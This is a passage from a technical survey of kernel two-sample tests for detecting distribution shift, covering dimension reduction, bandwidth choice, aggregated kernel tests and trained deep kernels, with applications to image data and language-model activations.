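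*Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* applies a similar idea in the kernel's feature space. It splits MMD² into a sum of squared differences, one for each direction in that space, and keeps only the leading terms because the trailing directions are hard to estimate from a finite sample. In its simulations, this gave higher power than existing MMD tests. The test would still miss a shift confined to the trailing directions.

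### Random projections and autoencoders

A random projection multiplies every row by a random matrix, which is fast and needs no fitting. People usually justify it by saying that it roughly preserves distances between points, but with *k* = 32 a squared distance typically changes by about 25% after rescaling. This change is much larger than the effect of the earlier mean shift, which raised the average squared distance by about 0.01%.

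The 11-fold loss assumes equal variances, however. For Gaussian data with uneven variances, a random projection multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_{\text{eff}}/k}}$$

where *d*_eff is the effective dimension. If *d*_eff is 20, projecting to 32 dimensions costs only about 22% of the ratio. The projection is then a reasonable way to save computation, but it still doesn't increase power. On average it treats all directions alike, so it makes no difference whether the shift is in one coordinate or spread over many.

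An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row to *k* numbers and then approximately reconstructs the row from them. Training keeps whatever most reduces the reconstruction error, which is usually high-variance structure. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error finds the same subspace as PCA, so it has the same weakness. A nonlinear autoencoder can capture curved structure that PCA misses. An untrained autoencoder keeps its random initial weights, so it acts as a nonlinear random projection.

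### One test per coordinate

The tester can also compare each coordinate separately instead of combining coordinates into distances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of single numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Running it on each of *k* coordinates gives *k* p-values. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/*k*, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α however the coordinates depend on one another.

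This approach favours shifts confined to a few coordinates. The table compares it with the MMD test for a mean shift of one standard deviation in total, with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance and a power of 0.8:

| Coordinates tested | Where the shift is | Points per sample, MMD | Points per sample, one test per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | One coordinate | 459 | about 55 |
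| 4,096 | Spread evenly over all | 459 | about 8,500 |
| 32 | One coordinate | 48 | about 33 |
| 32 | Spread evenly over all | 48 | about 146 |

The last column assumes a test that compares means. The KS test needs somewhat more points to detect a mean shift, but it can also detect a change in the shape of a coordinate's distribution, which a nearly linear kernel tends to miss. Tests that examine each coordinate separately cannot detect a change in the correlations between coordinates if each coordinate's own distribution stays the same. The correction is stricter than necessary when coordinates are strongly correlated.

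Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions first makes the choice between the two tests less important. It also makes it harder to predict which test will have more power, because a projection can concentrate a widely spread shift in one component or spread a concentrated shift over several.

### Classifier outputs and *Failing Loudly*

A classifier trained for another purpose can also reduce the dimension. It turns each input into a short list of class probabilities, and the tester compares these between the samples. Researchers call this black-box shift detection because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

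In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Any such shift is guaranteed to change the distribution of the classifier's outputs if its confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for inputs from each true class) is invertible. There is no such guarantee for shifts within a class.

Rabanser and colleagues made the best-known comparison of these options in 2018–2019. They used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. PCA, random projection and the autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers, while the classifier gave ten probabilities. The ten simulated shift types included added noise, rotated and zoomed images, adversarial changes designed to fool the classifier, and the removal of examples from one class. Most affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images,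 and Rabanser and colleagues repeated everything on five random splits of the data. These are the average detection rates at a level of 0.05:

| Data tested | One test per coordinate, 100 samples | One test per coordinate, 1,000 samples | MMD, 100 samples | MMD, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
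| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Classifier probabilities | **0.47** | **0.70** | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Classifier probabilities did best with one test per coordinate, but with MMD they did worse than raw pixels at 1,000 samples. PCA helped the MMD test at 100 samples and made no difference at 1,000. Random projection did not cause a large loss. This fits the calculation for uneven variances, since 32 principal components hold about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

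The benefit of reduction for MMD is less certain than it appears in the table. The printed kernel formula uses the unsquared median distance, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues did, and this may have weakened the test on raw pixels. With only five splits, small gaps such as 0.47 versus 0.43 are also weak evidence of a real difference.

Detection rates for individual shifts differed widely from the averages. With 1,000 samples, classifier probabilities detected 83% of the adversarial shifts, compared with 40% for MMD on untrained-autoencoder features. An adversarial change is designed to change the classifier's output, even if it barely alters the image. Neither method detected more than 10% of the shifts with the weakest noise.

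Removing examples from one class is label shift, which the guarantee covers, but tests on classifier probabilities detected it only 7% of the time with 100 samples and 40% with 1,000. Removing a tenth of the examples in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share only from 10% to about 9%, and the guarantee doesn't specify how many samples are needed to detect such a small change.

Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, a documentation page for the monitoring library Alibi Detect, cites the study when advising users to reduce the dimension of their data before an MMD test. The library's built-in options for this include untrained autoencoders and classifier probabilities, and the documentation notes that classifier probabilities focus on label shift.

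### Features built from activations

Class probabilities discard most of what a network computes about an input. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) used the activations of an inner layer to try to keep more, again in image classifiers. It averaged the layer's response over training examples from each class, then described a new input by its distance from each class average, which gives ten numbers for ten classes.

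They define the response as a matrix containing each activation multiplied by each of the weights that carry it to the next layer. For a fully connected layer, the distance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MAGDiff}_c(x)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(a_j-\bar a_{c,j})^2}$$

Here *a_j* is the *j*th activation for input *x*, *ā_{c,j}* is its average for class *c*, and *w_j* is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The feature is therefore an ordinary distance between activation vectors, except that coordinates that influence the next layer more count more.

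Arnal and colleagues ran KS tests with the Bonferroni correction on these distances and on the class probabilities. The shifts were noise, blur and geometric changes at six strengths, affecting a quarter, half or all of the images:

| Samples | Average power, MAGDiff | Average power, class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.7% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 80.4% | 59.2% |

MAGDiff and class probabilities each provide ten numbers to the same test, so MAGDiff's gain in power comes from the features. The gain was largest for blur. When the strongest blur affected half the MNIST images, the test with 100 samples had a power of 92% using MAGDiff and 5% using class probabilities.

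Power also depends on the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, MAGDiff had an average power of 44.9% on the last layer, slightly below the 46.2% for class probabilities, but 53.7% on the third layer from the end. MAGDiff brought no improvement for label shift, where the class probabilities already summarise the relevant information. Combining MAGDiff features with class probabilities didn't help much either, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter correction for 20 tests.

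A version for language models would need to replace classes with groups of reference prompts, such as prompts on the same topic. Extreme coordinates could also dominate these distances, as they dominate the distances in a kernel.

### Tests on language models and embeddings

A modest number of principal components may keep a useful signal in language-model activations. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained linear probes to tell human writing from machine writing. In its detailed comparison, keeping 100 components instead of all coordinates changed the scores by at most 0.006 for one type of probe and 0.017 for the other. But the probes learned from labels, and a subtler difference might not line up with the leading components.

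Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, ran an MMD test with and without dimension reduction, though on digit images. They took 84 features from a network trained to recognise digits and reduced them to ten with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. With six images per sample, the test detected the difference between 0s and 7s in every trial, using either the 84 original features or the ten reduced ones. Because 0s and 7s are so easy to separate, the result cannot show whether reduction lowers power on harder cases.

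Their comparison of the 84 features with raw pixels is more informative. At a significance level of 0.01 with ten images per sample, the test distinguished 4s from 9s in 37% of trials using the 784 pixels and in all trials using the features. The network had been trained on labelled digits, so its features already captured the relevant differences in a few coordinates. Most of the gain probably came from that training rather than from the lower dimension.

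Reducing dimension may be unnecessary when the shift is large. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran an MMD test on the unreduced internal representations of four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The reference prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful. With windows of 100 prompts, the test flagged all 120 shifted streams, so reduction could not have raised the detection rate. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10% across the classifiers, but each rate was estimated from only 30 unshifted windows.

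Leong did find that reduction was needed for a related task, estimating how much more likely each prompt is in the new data than in the old. The method trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart. With the full representations of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the classifier separated the batches perfectly, which made the estimates useless. Reducing the representations to 32 principal components fixed this for both models, but the problem returned at 128.

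A classifier trained on high-dimensional activations can overfit. As a control, Leong randomly split unshifted 768-dimensional activations from a third model and trained a classifier to separate the halves. It was 94% accurate on its training data, but its AUROC on new data was 0.53, barely better than guessing. An MMD test with a fixed kernel can't overfit in this way, so reducing dimension matters more for methods that learn a direction from both samples.

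None of these studies measured how the power of an MMD test on language-model activations changes with the number of components. The calculations above suggest that this relationship will depend heavily on the layer, because layers differ so much in how they spread their variance.

### Shifts that disappear in the reduced data

Every reduction makes some shifts undetectable. If two different distributions become identical after the reduction, the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate, however many samples it gets. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this problem but speculated that such shifts may be "exceedingly unlikely" when nobody is trying to evade the test.

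Later results make that look optimistic, at least for reductions as severe as a single number. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitored two Qwen3 models that chose answers from lists of options. One detector reduced each input's final-layer activations to a distance from the nearest reference inputs. Another counted how often the model chose each label. The table gives the share of fully shifted streams that each detected, with the smaller model first:

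| Shift | Distance from reference activations | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | 97%, 98% | 97%, 94% |
| Different class proportions | 0%, 0% | 95%, 99% |
| Changed answer options | 1%, 0% | 70%, 64% |

When only the class proportions change, each input still resembles some reference input, so its distance stays normal. The activations may well contain the shift, and an MMD test on the full vectors might have found it. The distance detector missed changed options because Saeed and colleagues averaged activations only over the text before the options, which did not change. The label counts raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, against a target of 5%, but that hardly affects a comparison with 0%.

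A test can also be made insensitive to a shift on purpose. Mukherjee and Chang trained their digit network on noisy images so that it would ignore noise, and their test then failed to detect noise as strong as the image signal. They used the same images in the clean and noisy samples, which pushes p-values towards 1, so the p-values alone are weak evidence that the network ignored the noise. But MMD² stayed close to its value for two identical samples, so the noise had barely changed the features. This insensitivity suited their purpose, but it would be a failure for someone monitoring a faulty camera.

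They also argue that an embedding practically never gives two distinct works the same vector, so a test with a characteristic kernel is still guaranteed to detect any shift given enough data. But the noisy digits presumably had slightly different features from the clean ones, and the test still missed the shift with 200 images.

An attacker can deliberately search for shifts that a test misses. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, optimised shifts in text embeddings to evade a defender who tracked the mean, the covariance, the density of near neighbours and the kurtosis. The shifts evaded all four measures, and only a kernel test with a well-chosen bandwidth detected them.

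A tester who uses PCA can cover much of the blind spot by running a second test on the discarded directions and giving each test half the significance level. In the earlier example with 32 large variances, detecting a shift in the leading directions then takes 54 points instead of 48. A shift in the other directions, which the test on the leading components alone would never find, becomes detectable with about 515 points. Neither test detects a change in how the two groups of directions depend on each other.

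## Choosing and combining kernels

The kernel determines which shifts the test can detect, whichever columns the tester keeps. The median heuristic supplies one bandwidth, but no single bandwidth suits every shift. Without training a model, a tester can run several kernels at once or change how much weight a kernel gives each direction in the data.

### Why one bandwidth is not enough

If the bandwidth γ is far below the typical distance between points, only near-duplicates contribute to MMD². If γ is far above every distance, the Gaussian kernel is almost exactly 1 − ‖*x* − *y*‖²/γ², which gives

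$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}$$

where δ is the difference between the means. A test with such a bandwidth can detect little except a mean shift.

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the median heuristic's main weakness with a dataset called Blobs, in which *P* and *Q* differ on a smaller scale than most of the variance. Similarly, if activations cluster by topic, the median distance would mostly reflect how far apart the topics are, and the test could miss a change in phrasing within each topic.

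In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the bandwidth can matter. They tested whether two distributions were further apart than a tolerated amount, rather than whether they differed at all. They used two-dimensional Gaussians, with 150 points per sample and a significance level of 0.05.

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median heuristic's | Power of the MMD test |
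|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.04 |

The design probably explains much of the drop. The tolerated pair of distributions and the pair under test had the same difference in means and differed only in variance. With a large bandwidth, the test measures little besides the difference in means, so it can't distinguish the two pairs. For a mean shift in thousands of evenly spread dimensions, a bandwidth above the median doesn't reduce power.

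The shape of the kernel also affects power. Zhou and colleagues tuned each kernel on separate data and used it in ordinary tests of equality. The Laplace kernel had 99.8% power to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones, compared with 22% for the Gaussian kernel. On ten-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, the Gaussian kernel did better, with 71% power compared with 9% for the Laplace kernel.

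### Choosing a kernel without extra false alarms

Testing ten bandwidths at a level of 0.05 and reporting the lowest p-value raises the false-alarm rate above 5%. The rate would be about 40% if the ten tests were independent, but it is lower because tests at neighbouring bandwidths usually agree. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing the kernel on the test data leads to rejecting the null hypothesis "far too often".

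The median heuristic avoids this problem because it uses the pooled rows without their sample labels. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) show in *MMD-FUSE* that the same is true of any kernel chosen without the labels. A tester could train an autoencoder on the pooled activations and run the permutation test on its output without affecting the false-alarm rate.

A kernel choice that uses the sample labels is valid if the tester repeats it in every shuffle. For example, the statistic could be the largest MMD² across all the bandwidths, recomputed for each shuffle. The test then has the correct level but can lose power. MMD² has a different scale at each bandwidth, so the bandwidth with the largest values dominates the maximum, even if another is more informative. With a very flexible collection of kernels, the maximum may be high for every shuffle, making the value for the original labels hard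 to distinguish from the rest.

The most common solution is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and test on the rest, which leaves fewer points for the test. Kübler and colleagues instead use all the data for both and correct the null distribution for the selection. Biggs and colleagues say the corrected test has low power in practice.

### MMDAgg: one test per bandwidth

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduced MMDAgg, which runs a test at every bandwidth and raises an alarm if any of them rejects. It corrects the thresholds jointly:

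1. Choose the bandwidths without using the sample labels, and give each a weight *w*. The weights add up to at most 1, so ten bandwidths might get 0.1 each.
2. Shuffle the labels, say, 2,000 times, and compute MMD² at every bandwidth for each shuffle.
3. Pick a trial value *u*. At each bandwidth, set the threshold so that a share *uw* of the shuffled values exceeds it.
4. Make a second set of shuffles and count how often at least one bandwidth exceeds its threshold. This estimates the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure.
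5. Adjust *u* to the largest value that keeps this rate at or below α.
6. Raise the alarm if the original MMD² exceeds the threshold at any bandwidth.

Setting *u* = α would give the Bonferroni correction. The second set of shuffles shows how often the tests reject together, and *u* can be larger when their rejections overlap more.

Even the Bonferroni correction requires a manageable increase in sample size. Detecting the earlier mean shift in 4,096 dimensions would take about 630 points per sample with ten bandwidths and about 760 with a hundred, compared with 459 with one. The increase actually required should be much smaller in this example, because all reasonable bandwidths give nearly the same test, so little correction is necessary.

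MMDAgg gains the most power over the median heuristic when the shift occurs on a scale far from the median distance, and loses a little when the median heuristic was already a good choice. The bandwidths at which the test rejects also hint at the type of shift. If it rejects only at small bandwidths, the change is probably local, such as a new cluster of near-identical prompts.

### MMD-FUSE: one statistic from many kernels

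MMD-FUSE combines the values into a single statistic before calibration. With *r* kernels of equal weight, its normalised version is

$$\mathrm{FUSE}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k}\exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2_k}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right)$$

Here *N_k* is proportional to the average squared kernel score in the pooled sample. The statistic is a soft maximum of the normalised values, never exceeding the largest and falling short of it by at most log(*r*)/λ. It is close to the maximum when λ is large and close to the average when λ is small, so with a small λ several kernels that each show weak evidence can together cause a rejection. An ordinary permutation test then calibrates the result, with no second set of shuffles.

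The normalisation may not put the kernels on a common scale for activations, although that is its purpose. If there are again 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the kernel scores at a given bandwidth are almost constant, and *N_k* measures their size, not how much they vary. The chance variation in the normalised MMD² is proportional to 1/γ², so it is 16 times larger at half the median bandwidth than at twice the median, and the smallest bandwidth dominates the statistic.

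That does little harm if the smallest bandwidth is sensible. For a mean shift in this setting, a quarter of the median is fine, but a sixteenth gives almost pure noise and could outweigh the other kernels. In MMDAgg, a useless bandwidth only uses up its share of the significance level. A tester who prefers MMD-FUSE could subtract the average kernel score before computing *N_k*, so that *N_k* measures variation. The subtraction uses only the pooled rows, so the test stays valid.

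MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg both run quickly on windows of ordinary size. Zhou and colleagues timed them with up to 400 points per sample and found that MMD-FUSE was faster up to 300 points and slightly slower above that. At 400 points, MMD-FUSE took 28 seconds and MMDAgg took 24, compared with 1,025 for a test that trained a deep kernel.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the MMD estimates in another way, accounting for the correlations between them. It reports that this method has higher power than single-kernel tests for a range of shifts and scales well in high dimensions.

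### What the optimality guarantees cover

MMDAgg comes with a minimax guarantee, which means that no test can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose that *P* and *Q* have bounded densities in *d* dimensions and that the difference between the densities has smoothness *s*, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Let Δ be the squared divergence between them, as in Cheng and Xie's result. With *N* points in total, the smallest Δ that any test can reliably detect is of order

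$$N^{-4s/(4s+d)}$$

A single MMD test can achieve this rate if its bandwidth shrinks at the right speed as *N* grows, but that speed depends on *s*, which is unknown. MMDAgg achieves the rate without requiring *s*, apart from a factor of log log *N*, which grows very slowly.

The rate depends heavily on dimension. With *s* = 2, detecting a Δ half as large takes about 5 times as many points in 10 dimensions and 32 times as many in 32 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the factor is about 10¹⁵⁴, and it would fall to 4 only if the difference between the densities had about 1,024 derivatives. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only after a severe reduction in dimension, or perhaps for data near a low-dimensional surface, where Cheng and Xie conjecture a rate of the same form with the intrinsic dimension in place of *d*.

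These figures describe the shifts in the class that are hardest to detect, such as fine ripples in the density. A mean shift is far easier to detect, which is why 459 points could be enough in 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to power on real activations, and may overstate or understate it.

Biggs and colleagues prove a different guarantee for MMD-FUSE, one that measures the shift by the MMD itself. According to Schrab's slides on *MMD-FUSE*, it requires MMD² to exceed a constant divided by the sample size for some weighted mixture of the kernels. When the mixture is a single kernel out of *r*, the constant grows with log *r*, so adding kernels raises the threshold only slightly. But the MMD² of a fair alternative falls as dimension grows, which makes the condition harder to meet at a given sample size.

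### Spectral regularisation

Another option is to keep one kernel and change the weight it gives to different directions. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* writes MMD² as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=4\sum_i\lambda_i u_i^2$$

Each *i* indexes a direction in the kernel's feature space, *u_i* measures how much *P* and *Q* differ along it, and the eigenvalue λ_i is its weight. The weights fall towards zero, and directions with small weights tend to capture fine detail, so a shift confined to those directions hardly changes MMD².

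Spectral regularisation replaces λ_i with approximately λ_i/(λ_i + *c*). Directions with eigenvalues well above *c* then get nearly equal weight, while those with eigenvalues well below *c* still get little. This resembles whitening in the feature space, with *c* limiting how much the test magnifies the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The earlier example with 32 directions of variance 100 and 4,064 of variance 1 shows the trade-off. If the kernel is nearly linear, its leading directions are close to the principal components. The table gives how many points each sample needs for a power of 0.8 when the mean moves by one standard deviation along a single direction. The middle column uses a *c* equivalent to a variance of 10.

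| Direction of the shift | MMD | Spectral regularisation | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 48 | 68 | 459 |
| Low variance | about 4,000 | about 610 | 459 |

Moderate regularisation performs slightly worse in the first row but much better in the second. These figures assume the covariance matrix is known exactly, so the gain would be smaller in practice, as with ordinary whitening.

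*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* also shows that regularisation and a small bandwidth have similar effects, since both increase the relative weight of fine detail. A Matérn or Laplace kernel with a fixed bandwidth can achieve the minimax rate as *c* shrinks, provided the data meet an extra condition, such as lying in a bounded region. The Gaussian kernel gives so little weight to fine detail that the proof requires the bandwidth to shrink as well. Since the best *c* depends on the unknown smoothness, the paper proposes a test that combines a grid of bandwidths and values of *c*, and proves that this test is minimax optimal up to a log log factor.

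The slowest step is an eigendecomposition, whose running time grows as the cube of the number of rows. If the covariance comes from the pooled sample, shuffling the labels doesn't change it, so the tester needs only one decomposition for each kernel.

### Directional components and kernel likelihood ratios

*Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* keeps only the leading directions, which is nearly the opposite of regularisation. In the example above, it would behave like PCA and never detect the low-variance shift. The two methods rest on different assumptions about where undetected shifts are likely to be, and only knowledge of the data can show which assumption is right.

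The directional test relies on a clear gap between the last eigenvalue it keeps and the first it drops. For a Gaussian kernel and a gap of 0.1, the paper's error bound applies with 90% confidence only above about 38,000 rows. Such bounds are usually loose, so the test may work with far fewer. But if all 4,096 directions have equal variance, thousands of consecutive eigenvalues after the first are about 0.00009 each, with no clear gap between them, so the method is better suited to activations in which a few directions have much more variance than the rest.

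Where it applies, the directional test's gains in power are clearest in high dimensions and when one sample is much larger than the other, such as a large reference sample and a small target window. The leading directions change little with the bandwidth, so the choice of kernel matters less. The test replaces permutation with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates the null distribution from the estimated eigenvalues and takes much less time. Unlike a permutation test, the bootstrap has the correct false-alarm rate only approximately, in large samples.

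In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) compare covariances in the feature space as well as means. They represent each sample by a Gaussian in that space and compute a regularised KL divergence between the two Gaussians. Without regularisation and with unlimited data, the divergence would be zero if *P* = *Q* and infinite otherwise, however small the shift. They report large gains in power over existing methods, especially for weak signals in high dimensions.

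Small shifts can still be hard to detect even though the divergence is infinite. The earlier lower bound for mean shifts in Gaussian data with equal variances still applies, so any gain must come from other shifts or from uneven variances. Comparing covariances also adds little on its own, because the squared difference between two uncentred covariances in the feature space equals the MMD² for the squared kernel, and squaring a Gaussian kernel only divides its bandwidth by √2. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from reweighting the directions, as in spectral regularisation.

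The likelihood-ratio test should suit changes in spread or correlation that leave the means unchanged, but it may lose some power on a pure mean shift. It also takes a lot of computation, because the two covariances depend on the sample labels and the tester has to recompute the divergence for every shuffle.

### When a faster approximation is worthwhile

The full MMD test compares every pair of rows. With 1,500 prompts in each sample, that is about 4.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds. Approximations matter when each token is a row, or when a monitor runs many tests on large windows.

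Block tests work like the earlier linear-time test but use larger groups of points, so they make more comparisons and take longer. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with *r* random cosine functions and compare their averages, which takes time proportional to *nr*. This often works well, but the known guarantees need about *n*² features to match the full test, which would make it slower than the full test.

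*Compress Then Test* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2023) divides each sample into bins and selects a small set of representative rows from each. With 100,000 rows in 32 bins, the strongest compression keeps about 56 of the 3,125 rows in each bin. The permutation test then shuffles whole bins instead of single rows, and as few as 39 shuffles can be enough. In the paper's experiments, the method was 20 to 200 times faster than other approximate tests, with no loss of power.

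Their theory gives a weaker guarantee for high-dimensional data such as activations. For data with fairly light tails and a Gaussian kernel, the bound on the compression error includes a power of log *n* whose exponent is 17.5 in 10 dimensions and over 6,000 in 4,096 dimensions. A tester should therefore check the compressed test against the full one on a subsample. Compression also adds a fixed amount of computing time. In timings by Zhou and colleagues, a compressed test that combines several kernels took 47 seconds with 400 points per sample, about twice as long as MMDAgg.

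*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) removes the shuffling instead. The test goes through the data in order and compares each new pair of points, one from each sample, with all the earlier pairs, so it still compares every pair of rows, but only once. When nothing has shifted, the normalised statistic approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so the threshold at a level of 0.05 is 1.645.

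The paper describes the loss of power as minor, but it may be larger for activations, because the test averages over the earlier pairs at each step and so gives too much weight to early comparisons based on few points. Under the earlier Gaussian approximation, this test needs about 770 points per sample in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 459 for the full test. Shuffling a stored table of kernel scores takes little compute at that size, so the full permutation test is the better choice when prompts are scarce.

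## Learning a kernel or classifier from the data

All the tests so far use a preset kernel or a short list of them. A tester can instead train a kernel or classifier to tell the two samples apart. If training finds the direction of the shift, the test no longer adds up noise from thousands of other directions. But training needs data, and reusing that data for the test would cause extra false alarms.

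### The training objective

When *P* and *Q* differ, the MMD² estimate from *n* points per sample is roughly Gaussian around the true MMD², with standard deviation σ₁/√*n*. When nothing has shifted, the estimate varies on a smaller scale, 1/*n*, so the threshold of a permutation test is about *c*/*n* for some constant *c*. The probability that the estimate exceeds this threshold is

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2-c/n}{\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1}-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_1}\right)$$

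As before, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The subscript in σ₁ distinguishes it from σ, the standard deviation of a single coordinate. MMD², σ₁ and *c* all depend on the kernel.

The term with MMD² grows as √*n*, and the term with *c* shrinks as 1/√*n*. For large *n*, the most powerful kernel is therefore roughly the one that maximises

$$J=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1}$$

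Sutherland and colleagues proposed this objective. In their 2020 paper on deep kernels, Liu and colleagues proved that maximising an estimate of *J* on a training sample leads to the best kernel in the class as the sample grows, if there is a single best one.

Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because it would reward scaling up the kernel, which doesn't change the test. Even at a fixed scale, a large difference can come with even more noise. Suppose the mean moves by 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. With a linear kernel, MMD² is four times larger along the noisy direction, but a one-sided test there needs 310 points per sample for a power of 0.8, compared with 13 along the other direction. Liu and colleagues trained deep kernels on four datasets, and the average power was 0.76 when they maximised *J* and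 0.65 when they maximised MMD.

Leaving out *c* can also mislead. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, point out that the formula without *c* never gives a power below 0.5, which matters for small samples and weak tests. The error can be large for activations. For the earlier mean shift of one standard deviation in 4,096 dimensions, with 50 points per sample, the formula without *c* gives a power of 0.99, while the true power is about 0.09.

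*J* also leaves out the noise that makes power fall with dimension. With a nearly linear kernel, σ₁ depends only on the noise along the shift, so *J* is the same whether the kernel uses all 4,096 coordinates or only the direction of the shift. The first kernel needs 459 points per sample and the second fewer than 20, a difference that comes entirely from *c*. In practice, training does penalise the extra noise, because the usual estimate of σ₁ is biased upwards. In a batch of 50 points from each sample, irrelevant coordinates would account for more than 99% of the estimated variance. This bias may help, and Deka and Sutherland found that the biased estimate worked better than an unbiased one in their experiments.

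### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region of the data in the same way. Liu and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem with a version of the Blobs dataset in which *P* and *Q* are mixtures of nine clusters with the same centres. The clusters of *P* are round, while each cluster of *Q* has its own shape, so no single bandwidth suits all nine.

Their solution is to pass the points through a neural network φ first:

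$$k_\omega(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x),\phi_\omega(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y)$$

The network turns each point into a list of features, and κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features. The other kernel, *q*, is a Gaussian kernel on the original points, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the bandwidths of both kernels, and ε, which together are written ω.

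The factor *q* lowers the score of two points that are far apart in the original data, even if the network gives them similar features. The ε term keeps the kernel characteristic whatever features the network produces. If training failed and the network gave every point the same features, κ would always be 1 and the deep kernel would reduce to *q*, leaving an ordinary Gaussian test on less data.

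For numerical data, Liu and colleagues suggest layers about three times as wide as the data. With 4,096 coordinates, their five-layer network would have at least half a billion weights, which is many to fit to a few hundred prompts. Their bound on the error in *J* grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights and shrinks only as *n*^(−1/3). A small network on a few dozen principal components, or even a single linear layer, seems a more sensible starting point for activations.

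*DUAL* (2025) extends the method by learning several different kernels at once and combining them. With one kernel, its objective reduces to the square of *J*.

### Train, freeze, test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the reference sample and the target window at random, each into a training part and a test part.
2. Draw a batch from the two training parts and estimate *J* from its kernel scores.
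3. Adjust ω to increase *J*, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
4. Freeze the kernel.
5. Run an ordinary permutation test on the two test parts.

The kernel does not depend on the test parts, so overfitting the network reduces the test's power but still leaves it with the correct level. The tester can also compare several network designs, as long as the comparison uses only the training parts.

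### Results on benchmark data

Liu and colleagues compared deep kernels with other trained tests at a level of 0.05. For real data, they trained on one subset and measured power on 100 others, and they repeated this ten times. The table gives the average power:

| Data | Points per sample | Deep kernel | Gaussian kernel with trained bandwidth | Classifier scores | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
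| Higgs | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Higgs | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | 400 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The Higgs data consist of four measurements from simulated particle collisions, with and without a Higgs boson. The MNIST test compares real handwritten digits with digits from a generative model. CIFAR-10.1 is a later test set whose creators tried to collect images in the same way as CIFAR-10. They had run what amounts to a classifier accuracy test and found no significant difference between the two datasets. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues trained on another 1,000 images from each dataset.

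On the synthetic Blobs dataset, with 360 points per sample, the deep kernel had a power of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for classifier scores and 0.84 for classifier accuracy. Another synthetic dataset consisted of ten-dimensional mixtures of two Gaussians that differed only in the covariance of one pair of coordinates. With a sample size of 4,000, the deep kernel had a power of 0.66 on this dataset, compared with 0.59 for scores and 0.47 for accuracy.

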